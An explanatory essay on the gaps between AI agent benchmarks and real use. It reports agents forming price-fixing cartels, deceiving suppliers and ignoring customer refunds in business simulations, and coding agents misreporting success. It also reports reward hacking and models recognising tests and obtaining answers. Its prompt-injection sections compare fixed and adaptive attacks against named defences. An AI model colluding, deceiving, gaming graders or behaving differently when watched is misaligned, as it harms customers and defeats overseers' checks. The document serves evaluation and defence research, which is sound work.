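On average, each agent earns $35 when there are two, earns $1.67 when there are six, and loses $5 when there are ten. The ten agents lose money because together they spend $150 on a bargain worth $100.

The agents could respond by searching less often. If each of the ten skips one search in three at random, their average profit rises to almost exactly zero, and no agent can then do better by searching more or less often. So even agents that adapt perfectly to one another earn almost nothing from work that looked worth $85 in the test.

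Scripted rivals don't fix the problem, because the score then mostly reflects the speed that the test's author chose for them. If they are always slower than the agent, it earns $85 again, and if they are always faster, it loses $15 every time.

### The same models alone and in competition

Li and colleagues, who counted kept promises in a simulated vending market called Vending-Bench Arena, also compared what 12 models earned there with what they earned running a vending-machine business alone in Vending-Bench. Both simulations come from Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses. In Arena, competing agents share a location and its customers, and can see each other's prices and stock. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes out of business after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees.

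The models made an average profit of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena, 53% less. Nine of the 12 earned less in competition and three earned slightly more.

Li and colleagues checked this result with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each model with itself. The test ranks the 12 differences by size, regardless of direction, from 1 for the smallest to 12 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the gains. If competition made no difference, all 4,096 possible patterns of gains and losses would be equally likely. The test gave a p-value of 0.021, which corresponds to a rank sum of 10 for the three gains. Only 43 of the 4,096 patterns have a sum of 10 or less. Doubling this to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction gives 86/4,096, or 0.021.

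Most of the evidence comes from the size of the losses. A test that only counted nine losses against three gains would give a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence.

The most capable models lost the most, while many of the smaller ones stayed near break-even. Some of that pattern may be luck, because a model with a lucky solo score tends to do worse in any second test. But that effect wouldn't lower the average of all 12 models. Competition didn't consistently put agents out of business sooner. Five models lasted equally long in both settings, five lasted longer alone, and two lasted much longer in the Arena.

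The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competing for customers, because Arena agents could also email each other and trade. The emails included false claims and threats, but Li and colleagues don't attribute the lost profit to them. An agent could also earn less without making worse decisions, since it had to share its customers.

A solo test can be demanding and still leave out rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the solo test includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. Claude Opus 5 ended with an average of $11,182 over five runs, the top score on the leaderboard according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. In an Arena round in July 2026, it ended with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. One round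 with such a small difference isn't enough to establish which model competes better.

### Scripted rivals and language-model rivals

A business test can lead to the wrong choice of agent even when it includes rivals. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models run a simulated cereal manufacturer. Over six rounds of 30 simulated days, each agent set prices for 12 products and decided how much to produce, what materials to buy and how to spend its marketing budget. The score was the company's estimated value at the end.

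Each model faced the same 100 business problems in two settings. In Solo, it competed against five companies that followed fixed rules, such as a cautious one and an aggressive one. In Arena, all six models competed in one market. Both settings had six companies, so only the kind of rival changed.

| Model | Average value with scripted rivals (millions) | Average value with model rivals (millions) | Change, with 95% interval |
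|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252.3 | 234.7 | −17.6 (−29.8 to −5.4) |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 205.9 | 187.1 | −18.7 (−29.9 to −7.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 186.4 | 194.8 | +8.4 (−2.8 to +19.5) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181.3 | 188.2 | +6.9 (−4.9 to +19.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 176.8 | 174.0 | −2.8 (−14.6 to +8.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169.4 | 264.0 | +94.5 (+78.7 to +110.4) |

Gemini had the lowest average against scripted rivals, where it came last on 22% of problems. Against other models, it had the highest average and never came last. A company that chose its agent from the Solo results would have picked DeepSeek over Gemini, the best performer in the shared market.

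Competition with other models doesn't always lower scores. The average score across all six models rose by about 6%, entirely because of Gemini. The scripted test was too optimistic for DeepSeek and Qwen and far too pessimistic for Gemini. The changes for the other three models could be due to chance.

The same model did best in both settings on only 21 of the 100 problems. If every model won equally often and the results in the two settings were unrelated, this would happen on about 17. But each model attempted each problem only once per setting, so some of the differences are probably luck. Running the scripted setting twice would show how often the winner changes when the rivals stay the same. Gemini's average gain is far outside the margin of error, so luck can't account for it.

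Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemini is better at responding to competitors and DeepSeek is better at planning on its own. This describes the result more than it explains it, and they leave possible causes, such as following rivals' prices, for later work. They also warn that the providers may have changed the models between the two sets of runs. The experiment used only one group of six models, and a different group might produce a different winner.

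### Equal accuracy, unequal market share

Competition can also separate agents that perform equally well on a standard test. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing question-answering systems by letting simulated users choose among them. In the demonstration, seven systems first answered the same 500 factual questions. Ten simulated users then chose which system to ask, usually preferring systems that had answered them correctly before. Six systems were available from the start, and the seventh joined halfway through.

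DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had almost the same accuracy score, 27.6 and 27.7 out of 100. After the seventh system joined, DeepSeek received 11.6% of the questions and Llama received 5.6% in one simulation. In a second simulation, DeepSeek received 12.0% and Llama 4.6%. Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 36.0% of the questions when it joined late, compared with 57.8% over the same period when it was there from the start.

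With only ten users, a few lucky answers early on can shape the whole market, so these shares are an illustration and not a forecast. Unlike the business agents in *ERPBench*, the systems also didn't react to one another. The accuracy test correctly measured how often each system was right, but a developer forecasting sales would also need to know when rivals entered and how users form habits.

### When rivals keep prices high

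Rivals can also raise an agent's profit, at the customers' expense. Suppose two shops pay $30 for the same kettle. Each week 100 customers are willing to pay up to $50, and they buy from the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. The tested agent runs one of the shops:

| Rival in the test | Agent's weekly profit | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $50 |
| A script that cuts its price until it reaches cost | About $0 | About $30 |
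| Another agent that also holds its price at $50 | $1,000 | $50 |

Replacing the price-cutting script with the other agent raises the tested agent's profit by $1,000 and costs customers $2,000. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found that GPT-4's behaviour depended on its rivals in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. It made close to the most profitable choices when its rival followed a fixed strategy or chose its best reply to recent results. When language-model agents faced each other, they produced less and the price rose. A test against only the simpler rivals would have missed this behaviour. The highest prices were 200% of the competitive level according to the body of the paper, but 200% above that level according to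 the abstract. Forcing the few largest firms to use the best-reply rule brought prices back to the competitive level.

Tacit collusion also depends on how a developer connects the model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets like the kettle example, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full price history of both sellers, could keep prices high when they faced agents of the same design. Other agents received a summary of past results and only occasionally chose a range of prices with a probability for each. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't judge such agents from the model and its instructions alone.

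In the same study, two sellers that used a standard learning algorithm called UCB instead of a language model also kept prices near the maximum, although most other standard algorithms ended near the competitive level. Collusion may be weaker in real markets than in these simulations, where the sellers are often identical. Li and colleagues cite research that found that collusion between pricing agents weakens when the agents differ, as they usually would in practice.

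Agents that can send messages sometimes propose open price-fixing. In one email from Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. About a fifth of the emails that Li and colleagues classified as misaligned involved collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

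### Better for whom

A successful cartel scores well on a test that measures only profit. The owner may want that profit, but customers pay for it, and price-fixing is illegal in the United States and the European Union. If the simulation has no regulator, the score leaves out possible fines and so overstates even the profit the owner can expect.

An agent can also gain at its customers' expense without help from a rival. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set its Vending-Bench record while ignoring refund requests and inventing competing offers from suppliers. Ignoring a refund request saves money in a one-year simulation, but a real shop that did this could lose customers or face legal claims.

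In the bargain example, an owner who buys a slightly faster agent can go from losing $5 per search to gaining $85. The nine rival owners then lose $15 each, and the group still spends $150 to win $100, so the faster agent creates no value for anyone but its owner. If the other owners buy the same agent, the advantage disappears, much as published trading strategies lose their returns when other investors copy them.

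### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that simulations fail to capture how agents behave under real economic and social pressure (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*).

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early trial in 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. The shop had a competitor of sorts, a staff fridge with free Coke Zero, and the agent kept charging $3 for the same drink even after a customer pointed this out. But most of its trouble had little to do with competition. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid, and it gave employees discounts and free items when they asked.

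A later report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which the agents had newer models and better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare, but people still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

Two businesses that opened in April 2026 have to compete for customers among the general public. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Later that month, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described the shop as struggling,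 with no price tags and high prices. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as having no customers and losing money fast.

The other business is a café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that was for setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in sales, or more.

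These results are much worse than the profits in Vending-Bench, but the difference doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because a café and a vending machine are different businesses and many new cafés with human managers lose money too. Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing the café with a similar business that has few rivals nearby. Separating that effect from the agent's own mistakes would also take a comparison with a human manager in the same location.

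## Tests with no attacker or a fixed one

Unlike a competitor, who takes business away from an agent, an attacker tries to make the agent work against its own user. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a complaint form, to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's own. This can succeed because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and may treat part of the material as an instruction.

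### Three test designs

The refund harness, like τ-bench, contains no attacker. Every complaint is sincere, so an agent that obeys whatever it reads is not penalised. Such a test can even give the less secure agent a higher score, because defences against prompt injection often interfere with ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. A GPT-4o-mini agent completed 66.7% of tasks without the filter and 43.9% with it. A developer who saw only those two scores would leave the filter out. But when the experimenters added one well-known attack, the agent without the filter did what the attacker wanted in 58.6% of cases.

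A second design uses a fixed list of attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, simulates a bank, a travel agency, a messaging service and an office. Each case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The harness plants prewritten text in the records, and the grader checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it did. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published rates still come from fixed lists.

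In the third design the attacker adapts. A program or a person sees how the tested agent responded, revises the text and tries again.

### The average of a list and the maximum of a search

Let *q*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in case *c* and 0 if it fails. A fixed test runs the *m* attacks on a list *L* over *n* cases and reports the average. A real attacker looks for the best attack in *F*, the set of all attacks it can find:

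$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a \in L}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} q(a,c)\Big] \;\le\; \max_{a \in L}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} q(a,c) \;\le\; \max_{a \in F}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} q(a,c)$$

The first step holds because the maximum of a set is never below its average. The second holds if *F* includes everything on *L*, as it does when the list is public. Here the attacker is looking for the maximum, whereas for a developer who picks the top-scoring agent, the maximum overstates the performance they will get.

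Just choosing the strongest of several fixed attacks can make a large difference. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran five fixed attacks against an agent protected by PromptGuard, another filter. The attacks succeeded in 0%, 0%, 0.2%, 20.0% and 31.2% of cases, an average of 10.3%. An attacker who tried all five and kept the best would succeed about three times as often as the average, without inventing a new attack.

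Repeating an attack also helps the attacker, since a language model may respond differently each time. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, reports that the US AI Safety Institute raised the average success rate of attacks in its tests from 57% to 80% just by repeating them.

Lists of attacks also go out of date. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST, the US standards agency, found that this success did not carry over to new attacks developed for that model.

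### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo

He and colleagues tested seven published defences, and one of their own called RETA, on an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B. They used five fixed attacks and six adaptive attack programs. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind:

| Defence | Best fixed attack (420 cases) | Best adaptive attack (40 cases) |
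|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

PIGuard looked like one of the best defences against the fixed attacks, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded against it half the time. Across the seven published defences, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose less, by 11.5 percentage points.

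The two columns cover different cases, which exaggerates the gap. Adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases, all ones in which the undefended agent had already fallen for a simple attack. The best fixed attack against PIGuard succeeded in 24 of the 420 cases, and the best one against the undefended agent succeeded in 194. If all 24 were among those 194, the success rate against PIGuard on vulnerable cases would be roughly 12%. That is double the 5.7% in the table but still far below the 50% for adaptive attacks, even allowing for a margin of error of about 15 points with 40 cases.

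### AutoDojo's results by defence and model

Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by running both kinds of attack on the same 389 AgentDojo cases. The fixed test used a single well-known attack. AutoDojo, their adaptive program, had six rounds of revision for each target. Each cell shows the fixed rate followed by the adaptive one, in per cent:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
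|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 → 52.4 | 6.9 → 8.7 | 50.4 → 34.7 | 22.6 → 16.5 | 0.3 → 1.8 |
| Reminder | 39.3 → 40.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 45.0 → 29.6 | 4.9 → 5.9 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Spotlighting | 51.7 → 46.8 | 3.1 → 5.4 | 54.5 → 36.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 → 49.4 | 3.6 → 5.1 | 41.9 → 30.1 | 21.3 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 → 28.0 | 0.0 → 5.1 | 0.0 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
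| ProtectAI | 7.2 → 15.4 | 3.1 → 2.8 | 4.6 → 6.4 | 4.6 → 7.2 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 → 33.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 14.4 → 26.5 | 2.3 → 14.7 | 0.0 → 1.5 |
| Progent | 8.2 → 7.7 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 3.6 | 2.8 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 → 6.4 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 3.9 → 9.0 | 1.3 → 2.8 | 0.3 → 1.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.5 |

PIGuard and DataFilter, which remove suspicious text, show the largest increases. Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL instead restrict what the agent may do, and their adaptive rates stay below 10%. CaMeL is the most secure of the ten set-ups, but the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks with it.

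The choice of model often matters more than the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never fell for the fixed attack even without protection, so any defence tested on it would look nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks also rarely succeeded against it, so the results of fixed and adaptive tests differ by less than two points. Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the rise from 0.3% to 1.8% is an increase from one successful attack to seven. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks rose from none to 109, which is far too large an increase to be chance. The filter also failed on a more capable model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 8.2%.

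Attack success also depends on how the user words the request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The second figure comes from only four different requests. Still, a test made up of precise requests will probably make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use, where people leave more to it.

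#### Where the adaptive rate was lower

In 15 of the table's 50 cells, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because AutoDojo was not searching all of *F*. Ma and colleagues started the program from known attacks but required it to return a new one, so that they could measure what adaptation adds. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which works well on a poorly protected agent, and AutoDojo's subtler texts were less effective there. Ten of the 15 cells are of this kind, with the fixed attack succeeding between 13.9% and 58.6% of the time. In the other five, both rates are low and differ by at most 1.5 points.

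A real attacker could use the old attack. The risk for the undefended Gemini agent is therefore at least 50.4%, and a report that gave only the adaptive 34.7% would be too optimistic. Ma and colleagues also say that a real attacker can achieve at least the higher of the two rates for each target.

### Why a failed search proves little

One successful attack proves that an agent is vulnerable, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They also tried an adaptive attack program called PISmith. For most combinations of model and defence, it never succeeded, so it had no signal about which attempts were better than others. They left these runs out of their results rather than report them as near-perfect security,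 because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed protection only against fixed attacks.

Data from He and colleagues support this caution. Their six adaptive attack programs succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 5.0% to 25.0% of cases, so a tester with only the weakest program would have reported a fifth of the strongest program's success rate. The undefended agent provides a clearer check because a simple fixed attack had already worked on all 40 chosen cases. The best adaptive program succeeded on only 23 of them, missing 17 for which a working attack existed.

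Even a competent search for attacks can miss a real weakness. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success. All 100 will fail about 5% of the time, so 100 failures don't rule out a 3% chance. With that chance, another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Developers can reply that adaptive tests assume a stronger attacker than most agents will ever meet, which is true of some tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. They assumed a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it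 in 24 hours. But nobody would rent a cluster to steal a $40 refund from a shop, so the shop's owner may find 90% a poor forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

But much weaker attackers also beat the fixed test, so the reply doesn't justify it. AutoDojo's attacker isn't told which defence the agent has or what the user asked for, and receives only the success rate of each text. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 26.0% of the time with just two rounds of revision, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with 12. Its rate fell to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues also gave it the filter's internal scores and the reason for each failure.

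Even this attacker has an advantage a real one might lack. Ma and colleagues point out that a thief can count the payments that arrive, but a shop that notices the first wrong payment may block the thief before the next attempt. Skilled people can also do well without special access. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition where 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. That is roughly 21,000 attempts per model, so the result doesn't show that successful attacks are easy to find.

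Adaptive tests are also harsh because they put an attack in every case. If one request in 1,000 contains an attack and 28% of attacks succeed, the shop suffers 28 hijackings per 100,000 requests. But attacks may not stay that rare, because anyone who finds a text that works can easily send it again or share it with others who can use it too.

### What a test should state

Adaptive attacks can succeed at very different rates against the same defence on the same benchmark. Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it more than 95% of the time, while He and colleagues found a rate of 52.5%, and Ma and colleagues found rates from 1.8% to 46.8%, depending on the model. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also describes the agent and the attacker.

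The description should cover what the attacker knows about the defence and the user's request, and what it sees after each attempt. The attacker in He et al. knows every technical detail except secrets such as passwords, while the one in AutoDojo knows almost nothing. The description should also cover whether the attacker may reuse known attacks, whether people helped, and how much computing power the search used.

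*AutoPI* recommends stating the number of attempts behind each rate. The tester has to define an attempt, because one round of AutoDojo tries the same text on several user requests, while four of He and colleagues' programs had budgets of 80 to 260 queries for each case. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) builds the number into its measure, the attack resistance rate:

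$$\text{ARR@}k = \frac{\text{scenarios in which the first } k \text{ attempts all fail}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

*Fair ASR* (2026), which studies attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content, plots the attack success rate for every budget up to a shared limit. The whole curve can change which defence looks better, as these invented success rates show:

| Attempts allowed | Defence A | Defence B |
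|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 55% | 15% |

A test with one attempt per case favours A, but a shop that lets anyone file unlimited complaints would be safer with B, provided that B still lets the agent do its job. The tester should therefore also report how many of the users' tasks the agent completes. On Dhouib and colleagues' Gemma agent, PromptGuard 2 cut successful attacks from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

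## Agents that exploit the grader or recognise the test

A harness may leave out attackers, rivals and confused customers. It also contains a grader and signs that it is a test, neither of which exists in the real shop. An agent can score too high by satisfying the grader without doing the job, or by behaving better than usual because it has noticed the signs.

### How graders go wrong

The refund harness grades the final state by comparing the shop's records with the expected records written by the task's author. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench run unit tests, short programs that each check one thing the code should do. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench uses two sets of tests, one for the repair and one for features that already worked. For results with no single right answer, such as an apology to a customer, developers often have a language model grade them against written criteria.

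All three methods can make errors in both directions:

| Grader | Wrongful pass | Wrongful failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The rules forbid a refund, and the agent leaves the records alone only because it misunderstood the request | The agent solves the problem in an acceptable way that the author didn't foresee |
| Unit tests | The new code fails in a situation that no test covers | A test demands a detail that the task never mentioned |
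| Language model | The model believes a false report of success | The model marks down a correct but unusual answer |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist from good practice in related fields and their own experience, and audited popular agent benchmarks against it. They define a benchmark as having task validity if agents succeed at its tasks exactly when they have the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader reports a pass exactly when the agent has succeeded. Outcome validity is hard to achieve because agents produce open-ended results. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the audit found faults in the version of τ-bench they used.

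The effect on the score depends on how often each error occurs. Suppose the grader fails a share *f* of the runs that really succeeded and passes a share *g* of those that really failed. An agent with a true success rate *r* then gets the score

$$s = r(1-f) + (1-r)\,g$$

Zhou and colleagues compared a researcher's verdicts with those of the language model that screened their participants' conversations. The model rejected 6 of the 40 conversations the researcher judged good (15%) and accepted 2 of the 11 judged bad (18%). With these error rates, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score about 45%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 78%, so the difference between them would shrink from 50 points to 33. The two rates are rough because they come from only 51 conversations, but random grading errors generally raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong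 ones.

### Customers who disagree with the grader

After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues also asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The grader passed 63.6% of the 495 conversations, so the approximate numbers are:

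| | Participant judged it successful | Participant judged it less than successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 211 | 104 | 315 |
| Grader failed it | 127 | 53 | 180 |
| Total | 338 | 157 | 495 |

If the participants were always right, wrongful failures (127) would outnumber wrongful passes (104), and the true success rate would be 68.3%, about 5 points higher than the grader reported.

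But the participants were probably sometimes wrong. A customer who gets a refund the shop's rules forbid will usually be satisfied, and may not know the agent broke a rule. If more than 23 of the 127 satisfied customers had missed a violation like this, wrongful passes would be the more common error. Other participants may have misread their script and asked for the wrong thing. The agent would then have done what they asked, and the grader would have failed it because the records didn't match the script.

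The count of 104 wrongful passes may also be too high. Survey participants could answer that the shop's rules had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly. The grader passed 81% of the conversations given that answer, and if the 104 include them, some of the 104 are correct refusals. So the study doesn't show whether τ-bench's grader is too harsh or too lenient.

It does show that the grader and the customers hardly agree. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the runs that the grader failed and 67% of those it passed. They also gave both groups nearly the same ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities. A shop can't use this score to predict whether its customers will be satisfied, although it may still care about the rules that the grader enforces and the customers don't see.

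### Code that passes the tests and fails review

The maintainers of a software project decide whether to merge a proposed change, or accept it into the program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the benchmark's score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the share of changes the maintainers would merge.

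That figure includes a correction for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points.

METR calculated its margin of error, about 5 points either way, as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap is therefore real, but it could be between roughly 17 and 30 points.

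Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the grader should not have passed them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Unit tests don't measure style, so the grader passed these correctly, but the score measures less than a reader might assume.

The maintainers also reviewed failed changes from 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a change worth merging. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2026 audit, described earlier, which found that most of the tasks models often failed had tests that reject working solutions. Both can be correct, because a faulty test matters only when the agent writes a good solution that the test rejects, and maintainers require more than working code. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

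Epoch AI was more optimistic about the benchmark, partly because maintainers had merged the original solution to each task, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. A merged solution shows that a task can be solved, but not that its tests accept other correct solutions.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and current models may do better. METR also found that the approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this evidence is weak, since the difference among models that led the field when they came out was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

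### Agents that learn the grader's weaknesses

The errors described so far are accidental, but an agent that learns from its scores can find a fault in the grader and exploit it repeatedly, much as simulated robots learned to slide along walls. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Reward hacking can make a grader's rare errors common. Suppose one task in five has a weak test, and an ordinary wrong solution passes a weak test one time in ten. The grader then passes 2% of wrong solutions. An agent that has learned to look for weak tests could raise that to 20% with the same grader. Error rates measured on an older agent may therefore be far too low for a new one.

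Capable models can also exploit a test without any training on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and obtained the answers. A score from such a run is a poor measure of how well the model does research. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve scientific software. The benchmark's developers found shortcuts in their pilot runs and redesigned the test before using it.

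Similar behaviour occurs in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had failed to convert one of them. A grader that relies on the agent's report would pass such work, but the user eventually discovers the problem.

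Cheating may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But less cheating in tests could mean either that models cheat less everywhere or that they have become better at recognising tests.

### Why recognising a test can distort the result

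Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in a share *a* of runs when it suspects a test and in a share *b* when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a share *u* of test runs and a share *v* of real ones. Then

$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (u - v)(b - a)$$

A model might break a rule 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 5% of real ones, it will break the rule in 1.9% of test runs and 9.6% of real ones. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the test is accurate, however often the model recognises it. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, the test overestimates how often it breaks the rule in real use.

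The first factor, *u* − *v*, is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three measures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for reasoning about how people oversee it.

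| Source of the conversation | The separate copy called it a test | The model said it was in an alignment test | The model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Counting only what the model says aloud would greatly understate how recognisable these tests are. But the first column shows what a copy of the model can work out when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the original model was considering whether it was being tested while it worked.

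Measures that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Based on its tests of unreleased models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

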